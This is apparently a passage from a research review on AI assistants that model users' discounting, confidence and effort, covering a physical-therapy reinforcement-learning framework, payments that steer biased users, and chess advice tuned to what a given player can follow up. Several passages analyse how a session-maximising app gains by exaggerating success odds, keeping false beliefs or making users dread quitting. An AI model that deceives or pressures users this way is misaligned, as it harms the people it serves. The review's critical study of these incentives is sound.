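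The app can intervene in two windows. In the first, nearer the goal, a message about either γ or p can change the user's decision, and which one depends on the type of user. In the second, further from the goal, only changing the burden or the penalty for quitting works. For the short-sighted user, the first window covers two to five steps from the goal, and the second begins at six. For the underconfident user, the first covers one to three steps. Users who already exercise without help need no message, as is the case for the farsighted user in the last four steps before the goal.

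The far window depends on the assumption that Shin and colleagues' B and D can be unlimited, which no real app could achieve. A message might make a painful exercise somewhat less unpleasant, but it could hardly make it pleasant, and daily warnings about quitting presumably become less effective.

### How strong the message has to be

A maximum of 1 shows what is possible in principle, but few messages will turn someone with γ = 0.1 into a person of perfect patience. Shin and colleagues therefore also calculate how effective an intervention has to be at each distance before the user acts. For the first two users in the table, the rule gives these thresholds, rounded up in the γ and p columns:

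| Steps from the goal | γ the short-sighted user needs (has 0.1) | Burden at which that user would exercise instead (has 1) | p the underconfident user needs (has 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No change | No change | Just over 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.001 | No value is enough |
| 5 | 0.95 | Below 0.001 | No value is enough |

At two steps, a modest reminder may be enough. At three steps, the app must either raise γ almost sevenfold or remove 98% of the burden. The lack of an upper limit on B is therefore less of an advantage than it seems, because someone who hardly values the future will accept hardly any burden for its sake.

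The last column shows that an underconfident user three steps from the goal has to believe the success rate is 0.69 before they will exercise, but the true rate is 0.6. An app that told this user the exact truth would get them to exercise from two steps away, but it would have to exaggerate to get them to exercise from three.

The parameters determine where the windows begin and end. For example, if the burden of a session doubles, the short-sighted user with γ raised to 1 exercises from two steps away instead of five. Shin and colleagues repeated their analysis with five newly drawn sets of parameters to see whether the pattern depended on one choice. In the third set, every user exercises without any message, so only the other four sets can test the pattern.

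### Repairing an impairment and compensating for it

Telling the truth to the user who thinks that sessions succeed 90% of the time would repair the impairment, but the user would then exercise from only two steps away instead of three. Raising γ leaves the false belief in place and extends the distance to eight steps. This is compensation, which means changing one parameter to make up for the effect of another, or pushing a parameter past its correct value. An app that maximises sessions has no reason to prefer repair, and it has a reason to avoid repair for this user because correcting the belief shortens the distance.

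*Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) analyses the same mechanism in a person with present bias who is unsure of their own ability. Suppose a task takes 3 units of effort now and brings a benefit of 10 later if it succeeds. Suppose also that the person gives anything in the future half the weight of the present (β = 0.5), with no other discounting. When planning ahead, they want to attempt the task if the chance of success is above 30%. When the moment comes, the 10 feels like 5, so the chance has to be above 60%. A person whose real chance is 40% therefore had good reason to attempt the task, but will do so only if they believe their chance is above 60%.

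Bénabou and Tirole weigh the motivation gained from such confidence against the harm it can do. Someone with the same inflated belief whose real chance is 20% will also attempt the task, putting in 3 units of effort for an expected benefit of 2. Inflated confidence therefore helps only people for whom the task is worth the effort.

Some evidence suggests that people compensate in this way without an assistant. *Beliefs as a Means of Self-Control?* (Bönisch, König and colleagues, 2025) models a student whose effort is proportional to β times the believed return to studying. If the student believes the return is 1/β times its true size, the two errors cancel and the student works exactly as hard as someone without present bias. With β = 0.5, that means believing an hour of study does twice as much good as it really does.

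To look for this, they repeatedly asked students in a microeconomics course in Berlin what score they would expect after 20 hours of study in the last two weeks before the exam, and after 40. The difference between the two answers rose by about 20% as the exam approached and fell by about as much afterwards. Because all the students had attended the same lectures but some took the exam seven weeks later than the others, the researchers could separate the effect of an approaching exam from that of new information.

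The sample was only 84 students, and the rise is statistically significant only when the two exam dates are combined. It also doesn't prove that the students exaggerated, since nobody knows how much 20 extra hours would actually help. But if Bönisch and colleagues have the right explanation, an assistant that corrected an inflated belief the week before an exam would remove a belief that was helping the student. When a person has more than one impairment, correcting one of them may not be the kinder choice.

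Changing the farsighted user's decision is harder to defend as assistance. This person's estimate is accurate and their γ is already 0.9, so the most effective message replaces a true belief with a false one. Whether an assistant may change a parameter that has nothing wrong with it is a moral question that the model cannot represent.

### Can a message change γ or p?

Shin and colleagues assume that suitable messages exist. For γ, laboratory experiments offer some support for this assumption. The 2019 review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* found that describing rewards differently made people more patient in 25 of 26 experiments. One method is to state when each option pays nothing. People offered $5 today or $50 in two weeks become more willing to wait when the first option reads "$5 today and $0 in two weeks". But these experiments mostly involve one-off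 choices about money, so their results may not carry over to doing exercises regularly with a sore shoulder.

Wang and Monterosso (2025) argue in *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* that framing can also help with habits such as smoking and overeating. They favour frames that connect a single choice to a general policy. In a physical therapy app, such a frame might make skipping one session feel like evidence about what kind of patient one is. In the model, this moves part of the distant consequence to the present.

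Another method is episodic future thinking, in which people vividly imagine events in their own future. Fontes, Tomlinson and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic Future Thinking as an Intervention for Alcohol Use Disorder*, tested it on 64 adults who wanted to drink less but had no immediate plans for treatment. It lowered discounting in the short term, and daily practice reduced the number of drinks per day, while a control exercise did not. This is close to the daily prompt the model requires, which has a passing effect on γ and a measurable effect on behaviour.

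Results for people with chronic diseases are more mixed. *Applications of episodic future thinking in patients with chronic diseases*, a 2026 review, covers 12 studies. In one, imagining three future events reduced discounting, but imagining only one did not. In another, a week of repeated sessions had no significant effect. Training on a mobile phone, the version most like a therapy app, also had no significant effect.

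Evidence on p is mostly indirect. In a 2026 study of home exercise after a stroke, *Breaking the adherence barrier*, self-efficacy predicted adherence better than motivation did, with standardised coefficients of 0.37 and 0.25. Doubt about success may keep people from exercising, but exercising may also make people more confident. If the second explanation is right, a message that raised confidence alone might achieve little. Self-efficacy is also not quite the same as p, because patients may be sure that they can do the exercises and still doubt that the exercises will help.

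### Do people try harder near the goal?

Because V(k) falls with distance, the model predicts that, with or without a message, a user who exercises at one distance will exercise at every shorter one. Willingness should therefore only grow as recovery proceeds. Psychologists call the idea that motivation rises near a goal the goal-gradient hypothesis.

Patients follow this pattern only some of the time. In *Trajectories of Adherence to Home-Based Exercise Recommendations*, a 2023 analysis of 173 people with low back pain, adherence increased for 43%, stayed level for 45% and declined for 12%. In *Exercise adherence and wrist function recovery after distal radius fracture surgery*, a 2026 study of older adults, the average adherence score rose from 58.6 in the second week to 61.8 in the fourth, then fell to 57.1 by the twelfth.

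These figures don't refute the model, because time since surgery doesn't measure distance from full recovery. But they suggest that the model leaves out the benefits of partial recovery. It puts all of the reward at the end, while a mostly healed wrist can already open a jar. The remaining improvement may then be worth less to the patient than the first part was, though the sessions are just as tedious. An app that assumed patients become steadily more willing to exercise would stop sending messages at about the time such patients begin to exercise less.

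### Rewarding exercise is not the same as rewarding welfare

The app's reward depends only on whether the user exercises, not on how well the user is doing. This difference matters most when the app appears to work best.

At a real success rate of 0.6, a user eight steps from the goal needs an average of 13.3 sessions. Each session has a value of −1 to them, and the healed shoulder has a value of 10. The programme is therefore a loss by the user's own values, and a perfectly patient user with accurate beliefs would stay at home. The overconfident user with γ raised to 1 still starts it, because they expect to need only 8.9 sessions. The app records a success every time this user exercises.

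Beyond five steps, no patient and well-informed user with these values would exercise. So in much of the far window, not exercising is the better choice for the user, at least by the model's own numbers. The app could respond by finding a less painful version of the exercise, which may make the programme worth doing, or by making the user dread quitting, which adds a threat and leaves the exercises as painful as before. Both produce the same number of sessions and earn the app the same reward.

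A physician has recommended the exercises, and for many patients the felt burden or lukewarm interest in recovery may well be part of the impairment. But then someone has to decide what the correct values of B and G are, because the model doesn't provide them.

The assumption that each effect lasts only one day adds a further risk. Suppose that daily reminders get the short-sighted user to start five steps from the goal, and that the user turns off notifications after gaining two levels. Three steps away and without reminders, this user no longer wants to exercise. They have done about 3.3 sessions for nothing, like the worker in Kleinberg and Oren's model who completes a first task and then abandons the project. A lasting skill or habit would avoid this, but the model includes neither. Its successor, *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful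 Tasks* (2024), keeps the one-day effects, rewards the app when the user reaches the goal and penalizes it for each intervention.

### Users who discount differently, and users who only look alike

People tend to discount along a hyperbolic curve, but these models assume an exponential one. Moore and colleagues examined how much harm this wrong assumption does. They distinguish two errors an app can make: failing to send a message on a day when the user needs one, and sending one the user doesn't need. They consider the first worse because the user then fails to reach the goal, while the second is only annoying.

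An app can avoid the first error by assuming that users are more short-sighted than they are. On the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + d), a reward keeps 50% of its weight after a one-day delay and 33% after two days. A standard exponential substitute for this curve, with γ = 0.37, gives 37% and 14%. Moore and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, an app using this value never misses a necessary message. They also derive another value that is equally safe and sends fewer unnecessary messages. The proof holds only if the app assumes that its messages are as effective as possible.

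In their simulations, the app with a well-chosen exponential model outperformed apps that modelled the hyperbolic curve when it also had to learn how likely the exercises were to succeed. Predicting the user's valuations more accurately did not lead to better decisions about when to intervene. All of these users were simulated, as were Shin and colleagues'. *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning* (Nofshin, 2025) describes a test with real people that was still under way in language learning, where participants are easier to recruit than in physical therapy.

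A more basic difficulty is telling the types of user apart. Nofshin points out that a person who heavily discounts the future and a person who sees little value in the goal may both avoid it, so their behaviour in a single setting doesn't distinguish them. Suppose a second user has a γ of 0.9 and accurate beliefs, but values a healed shoulder at only 2.2 instead of 10. This user also exercises only at the last step, so an app that records only completed and skipped sessions can't tell them from the short-sighted user. Raising γ to 1 would get the short-sighted user to exercise from five steps away, but the second user would still exercise only at the last step.

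## Learning each user quickly: the three-window policy

An app could tell these two users apart by sending a strong enough reminder five steps from the goal. But if it tries out messages on people, they may quit before it has learned much. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, by Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), assumes that an app gets tens to hundreds of interactions with each user. Comparable learning methods in robotics need thousands of interactions.

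Nofshin and colleagues call their framework Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning (BMRL). In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. A BMRL assistant assumes that the user is a planner with a few unknown numbers, such as γ and the burden of a session. It estimates those numbers from what the user does and then calculates which messages to send. A standard reinforcement learning program would have no model of how the user decides and would try messages until some of them worked.

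### What each side knows

The user knows their own γ, the burden, the value of recovery and the odds that a session will succeed. This knowledge is subconscious, so the user acts on these values but may not be able to name or change them. The assistant sees the user's level of recovery and whether they exercised, but it has to infer everything else.

The assistant can send two kinds of message. One raises γ, for example by asking the user to imagine a future event, and the other lowers the burden, for example by offering a badge. Both effects wear off by the next day, but on the day of the message the user plans as if the change would last.

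In this model, users judge their chances correctly, unlike in the earlier therapy-app model. This leaves out underconfident users, whom no increase in γ could help. A BMRL assistant would have to attribute such a user's skipped sessions to a low γ or a high burden, and it would have no message that addressed the underconfidence.

The assistant's rewards in the simulations are as follows:

| What happens | Reward to the assistant |
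|---|---|
| The user reaches the goal | +1 |
| The user disengages | −50 |
| A day with a message | −1 |
| A day without a message | −0.5 |

The assistant is rewarded for getting the user to the goal quickly and with few messages, and most of all for keeping the user from dropping out. It gets no reward for the exercise itself.

### The chain

The chain is the earlier series of recovery levels with more detail. Skipping a session can set the user back a level, which feels bad in itself. Quitting has a positive value, like relief. Users at the bottom of the chain are at least as likely to quit as those further up.

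Eleven numbers describe one person: four rewards, four probabilities, γ and the strengths of the two messages. With G for the value of the goal, b for the size of the burden and r = γp/z as before, the value of exercising at k steps from the goal is

V(k) = G · rᵏ − b · (1 − rᵏ)/(1 − γ)

The first term is the value of the healed shoulder, discounted for the time it takes to heal. The second is the burden of all the sessions until then. (G has one more factor of r here than γ alone would suggest from pG in the earlier formula, because the user enjoys the goal only from the day after reaching it.) The user compares V(k) with the value of drifting away, which combines the relief of quitting with the progress lost beforehand.

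This comparison gives every user a threshold, which is the greatest distance from the goal at which they will exercise. Within that distance they keep going until they reach the goal, and beyond it they never start. Each kind of message raises the threshold for a day.

### Where the three windows come from

Suppose a user will exercise without a message from one step away, and with a message from three steps away. At one step, the assistant should stay silent, because a message would carry a penalty and change nothing. At four steps, a message would also change nothing, because the user would skip the session anyway.

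When the user is two or three steps from the goal, a message works only for that day, so they will need another every day until they are one step away. If the assistant stops before then, it will still lose the user, and the messages will have been wasted. It should therefore either send messages until the user is one step away or not start, depending on whether reaching the goal is worth that many messages. The assistant thus has its own threshold, the greatest distance from the goal at which helping is worthwhile.

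Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best policy for any user on the chain therefore has at most three windows:

- far from the goal, the assistant does nothing, because no message works or the messages would cost too much;
- at middle distances, it sends a message every day, choosing the cheaper kind if both work;
- near the goal, it does nothing, because the user no longer needs help.

Any of these windows can be empty. If neither message has any effect on a person, for instance, there is no middle window.

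### Two users with the same discount factor

Nofshin and colleagues illustrate the policy with two very short-sighted users on a chain of five steps. Both have γ = 0.1, but the burden of a session is −2 for one and −0.3 for the other.

| Steps from the goal | Best action with burden −2 | Best action with burden −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nothing | Lower the burden |
| 4 | Nothing | Lower the burden |
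| 3 | Nothing | Raise γ or lower the burden |
| 2 | Nothing | Raise γ or lower the burden |
| 1 | Raise γ | Nothing |

The same pattern appears in a simple example where the goal is worth 10, quitting is worth 0, every session succeeds, and a message either raises γ by 0.3 or reduces the burden by 0.4, as in the paper's simulations.

One step from the goal, the healed shoulder feels worth 10 × 0.1 = 1 to both users, which is less than the high-burden user's burden of 2 per session. Raising γ to 0.4 makes the shoulder feel worth 4, which is enough to outweigh that burden, while reducing the burden to 1.6 is not enough. Two steps away, even the γ message fails, because the shoulder feels worth only 10 × 0.4² = 1.6 and the burden of the two sessions feels like 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.8.

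The low-burden user needs no help at the last step, since the value of a better shoulder (1) exceeds the burden of a session (0.3). Raising γ works at two and three steps but fails at four, where the better shoulder feels worth only 0.26 and the burden of the sessions feels like 0.49. Lowering the burden works at every distance, because taking 0.4 off a burden of 0.3 makes exercise slightly pleasant.

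An assistant that estimated only γ would treat these two people alike. If the high-burden user starts five steps away, they will never reach the one position where a message works, so in practice the assistant gives up on them from the start. This policy is easy to misread as offering late help.

The penalty the designer sets for each message can have the same effect, because it determines how badly injured a user can be and still get help. The low-burden user needs four messages from five steps away, and in the simulations their total penalty is small compared with that of losing a user. Suppose instead that each message carried a penalty of 15 points, and ignore discounting and the small daily penalty. Four messages would then total 60 points, more than the 51-point difference between a healed user and a lost one, so the assistant would do nothing. From four steps away, the user would need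 three messages, totaling 45 points, and the assistant would help.

### When two models of a person count as the same

Real people are more complicated than the chain model. Nofshin and colleagues use a concept they call AI equivalence to determine when that matters. Two models of a person are equivalent if they imply the same best intervention in every situation, once we match the situations in one to those in the other.

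Older definitions of equivalence are stricter, typically requiring two models to have matching rewards and transition probabilities, or matching values for every situation. AI equivalence doesn't even require the two modelled people to behave identically. If one user skips sessions out of boredom and another because of pain, but the same messages work for both at the same distances, the assistant can use one model for both users.

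The central theorem is that for any model of a person whose best policy has three windows, some chain has exactly the same best policy. The proof constructs the chain. If every session succeeds and skipping carries no risk, a user with γ = 0.5 will exercise only at the last step when the goal is worth 2 to 6 times the burden, from two steps away when it is worth 6 to 14 times, and from three when it is worth 14 to 30 times. Choosing the ratio of the goal's value to the burden puts the unaided threshold anywhere on the chain, and choosing the strengths of the two messages does the same for the other thresholds.

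The theorem covers several more realistic users. One is a user whose risk of dropping out declines as they recover, or anyone else for whom the advantage of exercising over quitting grows as they near the goal. Another is a patient whose progress has several dimensions, such as joint strength and the ability to do daily tasks, provided that all the shortest routes from giving up to full recovery have the same length. A third is a user who might quit abruptly for any of several reasons, such as a new injury. The theorem also covers some users who must take rest days to avoid exhaustion, and users for whom messages backfire. The assistant's best policy for this last group is to send no messages, just as it would be if messages had no effect.

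Some patients exercise willingly in the middle of the programme but lose interest as they approach full recovery. With them, the assistant should go silent and start again later, which takes more than three windows. The wrist patients whose adherence rose and then fell may have been such a case.

The theorem also weakens one of the framework's intended benefits. Nofshin and colleagues want behavioural scientists to be able to inspect the estimated numbers and learn why an intervention works for a particular person. But equivalence only guarantees that a chain recommends the right messages. It can do so with the wrong γ, so the estimates may not correctly explain the person's behaviour. Even if a suitable chain exists, an assistant may not find it in the time available.

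### Learning from simulated users

To test how fast the assistant learns, Nofshin and colleagues ran 200 trials, each with a new simulated person. Burdens ranged from −1 to −0.2, the value of the goal from 5 to 15, and γ from 0.01 to 0.99. The assistant estimated these values for each person by drawing random candidate sets and keeping the one that made the person's observed behaviour most likely.

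Each trial had 15 episodes with the same user, and each episode ended when the user reached the goal or disengaged. This makes learning about a user easier than it would be in practice, because real patients who delete an app rarely return to it so many times.

The results cover only simulated people who reached the goal under an "oracle", a policy that knows all of the person's numbers. This makes the methods easier to compare, but the scores don't show how many people such an assistant could help.

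The first of the five alternatives, a model-free program, estimated the value of each message directly from the rewards it received. A model-based program counted how often one situation followed another and planned from those counts. Two programs always sent the same kind of message, one to raise γ and the other to lower the burden, and the fifth chose messages at random.

When the simulated users actually were chains, the BMRL assistant matched the oracle in the fewest episodes, while the model-free program needed at least 100 episodes to do better than random messages. The BMRL assistant kept its advantage when the user moved through a two-dimensional grid equivalent to a chain. A program that plans directly on a grid of eight by five cells must distinguish 160 situations, because it also tracks which of four actions the user took last, while the chain still needs only eleven numbers.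 On large grids, the model-based program was no better than random even after 15 episodes.

### When the assistant has the wrong model

In the more informative tests, the assistant worked with users who broke its assumptions. The table compares its average reward in the sixth episode with the best alternative's in each test. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| How the user differs from the chain | Small difference: BMRL | Best alternative | Large difference: BMRL | Best alternative |
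|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the goal fluctuates | −5.53 | −14.76 | −6.90 | −14.66 |
| γ fluctuates | −7.75 | −15.83 | −20.70 | −21.19 |
| User sometimes picks the worse action | −7.23 | −16.01 | −24.27 | −23.39 |
| Burden fluctuates | −14.47 | −14.43 | −35.96 | −33.43 |
| Distance to quitting measured wrongly | −10.11 | −15.62 | −27.27 | −24.52 |
| Distance to the goal measured wrongly | −21.18 | −15.62 | −35.80 | −24.52 |

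With a fluctuating goal value, the gap is about 9 points. If lost users accounted for all of it, the BMRL assistant would be losing about 18 fewer people in every hundred. It had the better average in ten of the twelve tests with small differences, though the paper's text reports nine. A rough model of how people decide therefore helps a great deal when it is fairly accurate, but the advantage often disappears when the differences are large.

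Every method, including the oracle, does worse when the burden fluctuates. Nofshin and colleagues conclude that an app should track whatever predicts burden, such as the user's mood. That is sensible, but the test exaggerates the contrast between burden and the other rewards. In the version with small differences, every reward fluctuated by up to 0.5 in either direction. A change of that size hardly matters for a goal worth at least 5, but it can more than triple a burden of −0.2 or turn it into a pleasure.

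The assistant fails most clearly when it measures progress wrongly. In this test, the user moves on a grid whose goal isn't where a single chain would put it, so the assistant can correctly represent the distance to the goal or the distance to quitting, but not both. It does better than the alternatives when it is slightly wrong about the distance to quitting, but worse when it is slightly wrong about the distance to the goal. A therapy app would therefore benefit more from a reliable measure of how far patients feel from recovery than from a measure of how close they are to giving up.

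Nofshin and colleagues tested each error separately, so their results don't show what happens when several occur together. They also assumed that someone had already worked out how to translate a patient's condition into a position on the chain. A physiotherapist might be able to do that, but in other applications the assistant would have to learn it too.

### What the model leaves out

Nofshin and colleagues say that no psychological study has validated the chain as a model of people. In the model, messages never become less effective with repetition, although they often do with real users. The modeled users also don't learn from experience, whereas a real patient who has felt a shoulder improve will probably judge the next session differently. The framework is meant only for people who already have the goal in question.

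Another simplification is that users plan perfectly all the way to the goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) cites experimental evidence against this. In one experiment, models that planned only a limited number of steps ahead explained people's choices better than a model that planned to the end. In another, a mixture of planning depths fitted better than any single strategy. A user who looks only two steps ahead may skip the same sessions as one with a low γ, so a BMRL assistant could mistake one for the other.

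The chain also assumes exponential discounting. Moore and colleagues tested this assumption on simulated users who discounted along the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + kd), where k measures short-sightedness and d is the delay. An assistant that was given each user's true k and fixed γ at 1/(1 + k) did better than one that learned γ, especially in the early episodes, which suggests that an assistant shouldn't always try to learn γ. The fixed value's advantage shrank as the goal moved further away, and Moore and colleagues suggest starting with that value and adjusting it as data come in. With real users, k would have to be estimated, for example from a questionnaire, and they leave open how accurate such estimates would be. Sending a message every day without modeling the user produced unnecessary messages at a rate of 0.8, compared with 0.075 for the more cautious of their two fixed values.

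Their users still don't show the most troublesome effect of present bias, which is reversing their own plans. *Delta Matters* (Akagi and Kurashima, 2026) studies users who do, on tasks where progress accumulates towards a target before a deadline. Suppose someone with β = 0.5 and no other discounting has two days to do six hours of exercise, each day's effort is the square of the hours exercised, and success brings a reward worth 28 afterwards. On the first day, doing two hours now and four tomorrow feels like 4 + 8 = 12 units of effort, and the reward feels like 14, so the person begins. On the second day, the four hours take 16 units of effort and the reward still feels like 14, so the person quits.

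Akagi and Kurashima's results imply that, for tasks with this kind of effort and no discounting besides β, some combination of target and reward will make a person quit midway if β is 0.5 or less, but no combination will if β is above about 0.71. They cite estimates of β for real people of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. An exponential discounter never quits midway, whatever their discount factor, which is why a BMRL assistant can fall silent near the goal. If the user is present-biased and has a deadline, the assistant might fall silent just before they give up.

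### The missing test with real users

The direct follow-ups are still limited to theory and simulation. In *Leveraging Interpretable Human Models to Personalize AI interventions for Behavior Change*, Nofshin (2024) announced a study with a flashcard app, chosen because learning with flashcards also takes steady effort for a distant reward. The study would measure whether users complete their target number of study sessions in a week. Nofshin described it as ongoing in October 2025, and Nofshin's publication list, which runs to 2025, includes no results from it. A positive result would show that the app gets people to study more often, but not that they learn more or that the estimated γ describes them correctly.

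Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, also replace prior data with a small model of the user, which covers when people accept a suggestion and what they do otherwise. They warn that assistance can leave users worse off than no assistance, but their test used a toy environment. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) reports an experiment with more than 1,000 people in which reinforcement learning adapted an AI's recommendations to the individual and made decisions more accurate. This is encouraging evidence that such personalisation can work outside simulations, though advising someone on a decision is easier than keeping them at their exercises for months.

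## Chess advice under a budget: the best move is not always the best advice

The therapy app's messages are meant to change how much the user cares about recovery or how hard a session feels. An assistant can also help without changing how the user decides, either by changing how much the options pay or by changing a single action, such as one move in a game of chess. Both kinds of help must be limited, because payments cost money and constant advice takes up the user's attention and reduces their independence. The assistant therefore has a budget and must work out where its help will do the most good.

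### Paying users to choose better

In *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, Yu and Ho (2022) study an assistant that cannot act itself but can make actions more or less rewarding for the user. The weight the user gives to a reward t steps away can decline exponentially, decline hyperbolically as 1/(1 + kt), or, for a short-sighted user, drop to zero after a fixed number of steps.

Suppose a user at a fork can go left for 3 points now and nothing afterwards, or right for 1 point now and 10 points one step later.

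| User | Left looks like | Right looks like | Payment needed for going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 3 | 11 | None |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 3 | 6 | None |
| Hyperbolic, k = 10 | 3 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Sees only immediate rewards | 3 | 1 | 2 |

An assistant that mistook the last user for a patient planner would offer nothing, and the user would collect 3 points instead of 11. This mistake gets worse as the delayed reward grows. Yu and Ho prove that an assistant that wrongly assumes its user is unbiased can achieve an arbitrarily small share of what it could have with the right model of the user.

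They call a payment offered at the moment of choice an "action nudge", although a payment is not a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense. Their other instrument is to change the rewards before the user starts, as a website does when it redesigns its badges. The assistant then has to solve this problem:

maximise Σₜ Σₛ pₜ(s) · R(s, π(s, t)), subject to Σₛ Σₐ |c(s, a)| ≤ B

Here c(s, a) is the change to the user's reward for action a in state s, and B is the budget. The user's policy π is how the user chooses to act after the rewards change. pₜ(s) is the chance that this policy has brought the user to state s by time t, and R is the assistant's own reward for what the user does there.

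The problem is NP-hard, because a change to one reward can alter the user's whole plan. Yu and Ho get around this by assuming that the user usually, but not always, picks the action that looks best. Small changes in reward then cause small changes in behaviour. Their algorithm repeatedly picks a state and an action at random, calculates how a slightly different reward there would affect the assistant's total, and adjusts the reward accordingly.

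Payments at the moment of choice are easier to plan. They don't change what the user expects from the future, so the assistant can calculate the price of every possible payment in advance, as in the last column of the table. It then only has to decide how often to buy each action while keeping expected spending within the budget. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve. In simulations, these payments seemed to achieve more for the same budget, but the assistant has to pay every user separately, while one redesign can serve many users.

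Yu and Ho tested both instruments on 300 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each of six games, workers moved around a 10-by-10 grid to collect points, which determined their bonus. To make the workers short-sighted, the game showed them only the rewards within one, two or three squares. One group played the original games, one played with altered rewards, and one saw messages offering a bonus for moving in a particular direction.

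| | Altered rewards | Bonus offers |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in points | 142.9 | 119.2 |
| Points the assistant spent | 73.7 | 50.3 |
| Gain minus spending | 69.2 | 68.9 |
| Moves that the short-sighted model predicted | 54.2% | 68.7% |
| Moves that a model of an unbiased planner predicted | 36.9% | 45.9% |

Both instruments were worth their cost, even though the model of the user was wrong on between a third and almost half of the moves. But the workers were short-sighted only because the game hid most of the map, and an assistant that knew the map could have shown it to them for free. So the experiment is better evidence that a rough model of the user is good enough for placing incentives than that incentives can overcome people's existing biases.

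### What a position is worth to the person playing it

Advice on a single action needs no payment, but the user has to carry on alone afterwards. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in chess. The assistant can replace some of a player's moves, and its budget is the largest share of moves it may replace on average.

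Narayanan and colleagues judge a move by the human value function, which is the expected result from a position if this player, with their usual mistakes, plays on. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The obvious alternative is to play whatever a chess engine such as Stockfish recommends. Engines are far stronger than any human, but they judge a move by what happens if all later moves are excellent too.

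Suppose a player can choose between a sacrifice and a quiet move. The sacrifice wins if followed up perfectly, which this player manages 40% of the time, and loses otherwise. The quiet move wins 60% of the time for this player and loses otherwise. An engine recommends the sacrifice, but the human value function is 0.4 for the sacrifice and 0.6 for the quiet move.

If the player would choose each move half the time when left alone, the position is worth 0.5 to them. Advising the quiet move adds 0.1, while advising the sacrifice subtracts 0.1, so recommending the sacrifice is worse than giving no advice, even though it is the strongest move.

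In general, the gain from replacing the player's choice with action a in state s is

Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the human value of the position and Q(s, a) is its human value once a has been played. If the assistant may intervene only once, the player makes every later move, so Q(s, a) is exactly the result to expect after the advice. The best advice is therefore the move with the highest Q, and the best moment to give it is the position with the largest gain. A perfect player already chooses the move with the highest value, which leaves nothing to gain. Ordinary players often don't choose the move after which they themselves would do best, and these are the opportunities the assistant looks for.

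In a live game, the assistant doesn't know which positions are still to come. Suppose it can intervene only once. If intervening now would gain 0.1, but there is an even chance of a later position where it would gain 0.3, the assistant should wait, because waiting is worth 0.15 on average. This is an optimal stopping problem.

### Half a million simulated positions

Nobody can observe a player's value function directly, so Narayanan and colleagues estimated it from 256 million positions in fast games on the website Lichess. They trained a neural network to predict the move a player of a given rating would make and how the game would end. Ratings measure playing strength and ranged from 400 to 2800 in the training games.

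They then took 100,000 random positions at each of five ratings between 800 and 2400. In each position they compared the player's actual move, Stockfish's move and the move with the highest human value. The network played each game to the end 64 times, imitating players of that rating on both sides.

The move with the highest human value did best at every rating. Its advantage over Stockfish's move was about 2 percentage points at rating 800 and about 0.3 points at 2400. The advantage probably shrinks because stronger players are more likely to find the follow-up that Stockfish's move depends on. The test favours the method, though, since the network that chose the moves also played the rest of the game.

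### When frequent help reverses the advice

The human value function is no longer quite the right guide when the assistant can help again later. Suppose the sacrifice in the earlier example requires one difficult follow-up move. If the assistant can supply that move too, the sacrifice wins every time, and the engine's advice is best.

Narayanan and colleagues simulated whole games in which the assistant stepped in whenever the predicted gain exceeded a threshold, so lowering the threshold made it step in more often. For players rated 800, advice from the human value function beat Stockfish's when the assistant chose up to half of the moves. For players rated 2400, it did so only when the assistant chose at most 5% of the moves, or two in a forty-move game. At every rating, Stockfish's advice was better when the assistant intervened often enough.

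An assistant that helps rarely should therefore recommend moves the user can follow up on their own, while one that will help throughout the game can recommend what an expert would play. If an assistant expects to help throughout but is switched off halfway, it may leave the user in the kind of position they play badly.

Narayanan and colleagues also looked at where the assistant stepped in when it replaced about 5% of moves. For players rated 800, positions with a badly exposed enemy king were 18.6 percentage points more common among the interventions than elsewhere. For players rated 2400, this difference was not among the ten largest. In an analysis they describe as preliminary, they suggest that weak players need help to finish an attack, while strong players already know how.

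### Twenty players and 600 games

To test this with people, Narayanan and colleagues recruited 20 players through local chess clubs. Each played 30 games against the network from prepared positions. Ten games began after a move typical of players at that level, ten after Stockfish's move, and ten after the move with the highest human value. The players had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move.

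Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the move with the highest human value than after either of the others. At the lowest ratings, the differences exceeded 35 percentage points. Players rated above 2000 did equally well after that move and after Stockfish's.

The sizes of these differences are a poor guide to ordinary games, because the researchers used only positions where the network predicted a gain of at least 20 percentage points over both alternatives. They chose such positions because, with the average gains in the simulation, they might have needed tens of thousands of games to detect a difference. The study therefore shows that human-value advice can matter a great deal in some positions, but not that those positions are common.

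The result for strong players suggests that the network underestimated them. Seven participants were rated above 2000, giving about 70 games for each kind of move, enough that a true gap of 20 points would more likely than not have shown up. Searching for positions with large predicted gains also tends to select positions where the prediction is too high, so some shortfall was likely. At the lowest ratings, however, the real gain was larger than predicted.

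The players never had to accept any advice, because the chosen move was already on the board when they sat down. A club player might well refuse if an assistant recommended a modest move when a brilliant one was available. The method also doesn't make anyone better at chess. It steers players towards positions they can already handle, which helps them win the game but may not help someone who wants to learn to attack.

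Other chess research supports the idea that the best move is not always the best advice. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that engines often recommend sequences of moves that most players, particularly non-experts, cannot follow. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) applies this idea to partners who take turns, where the stronger partner should always leave a position that the weaker one can take over.

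### Users who follow advice only some of the time

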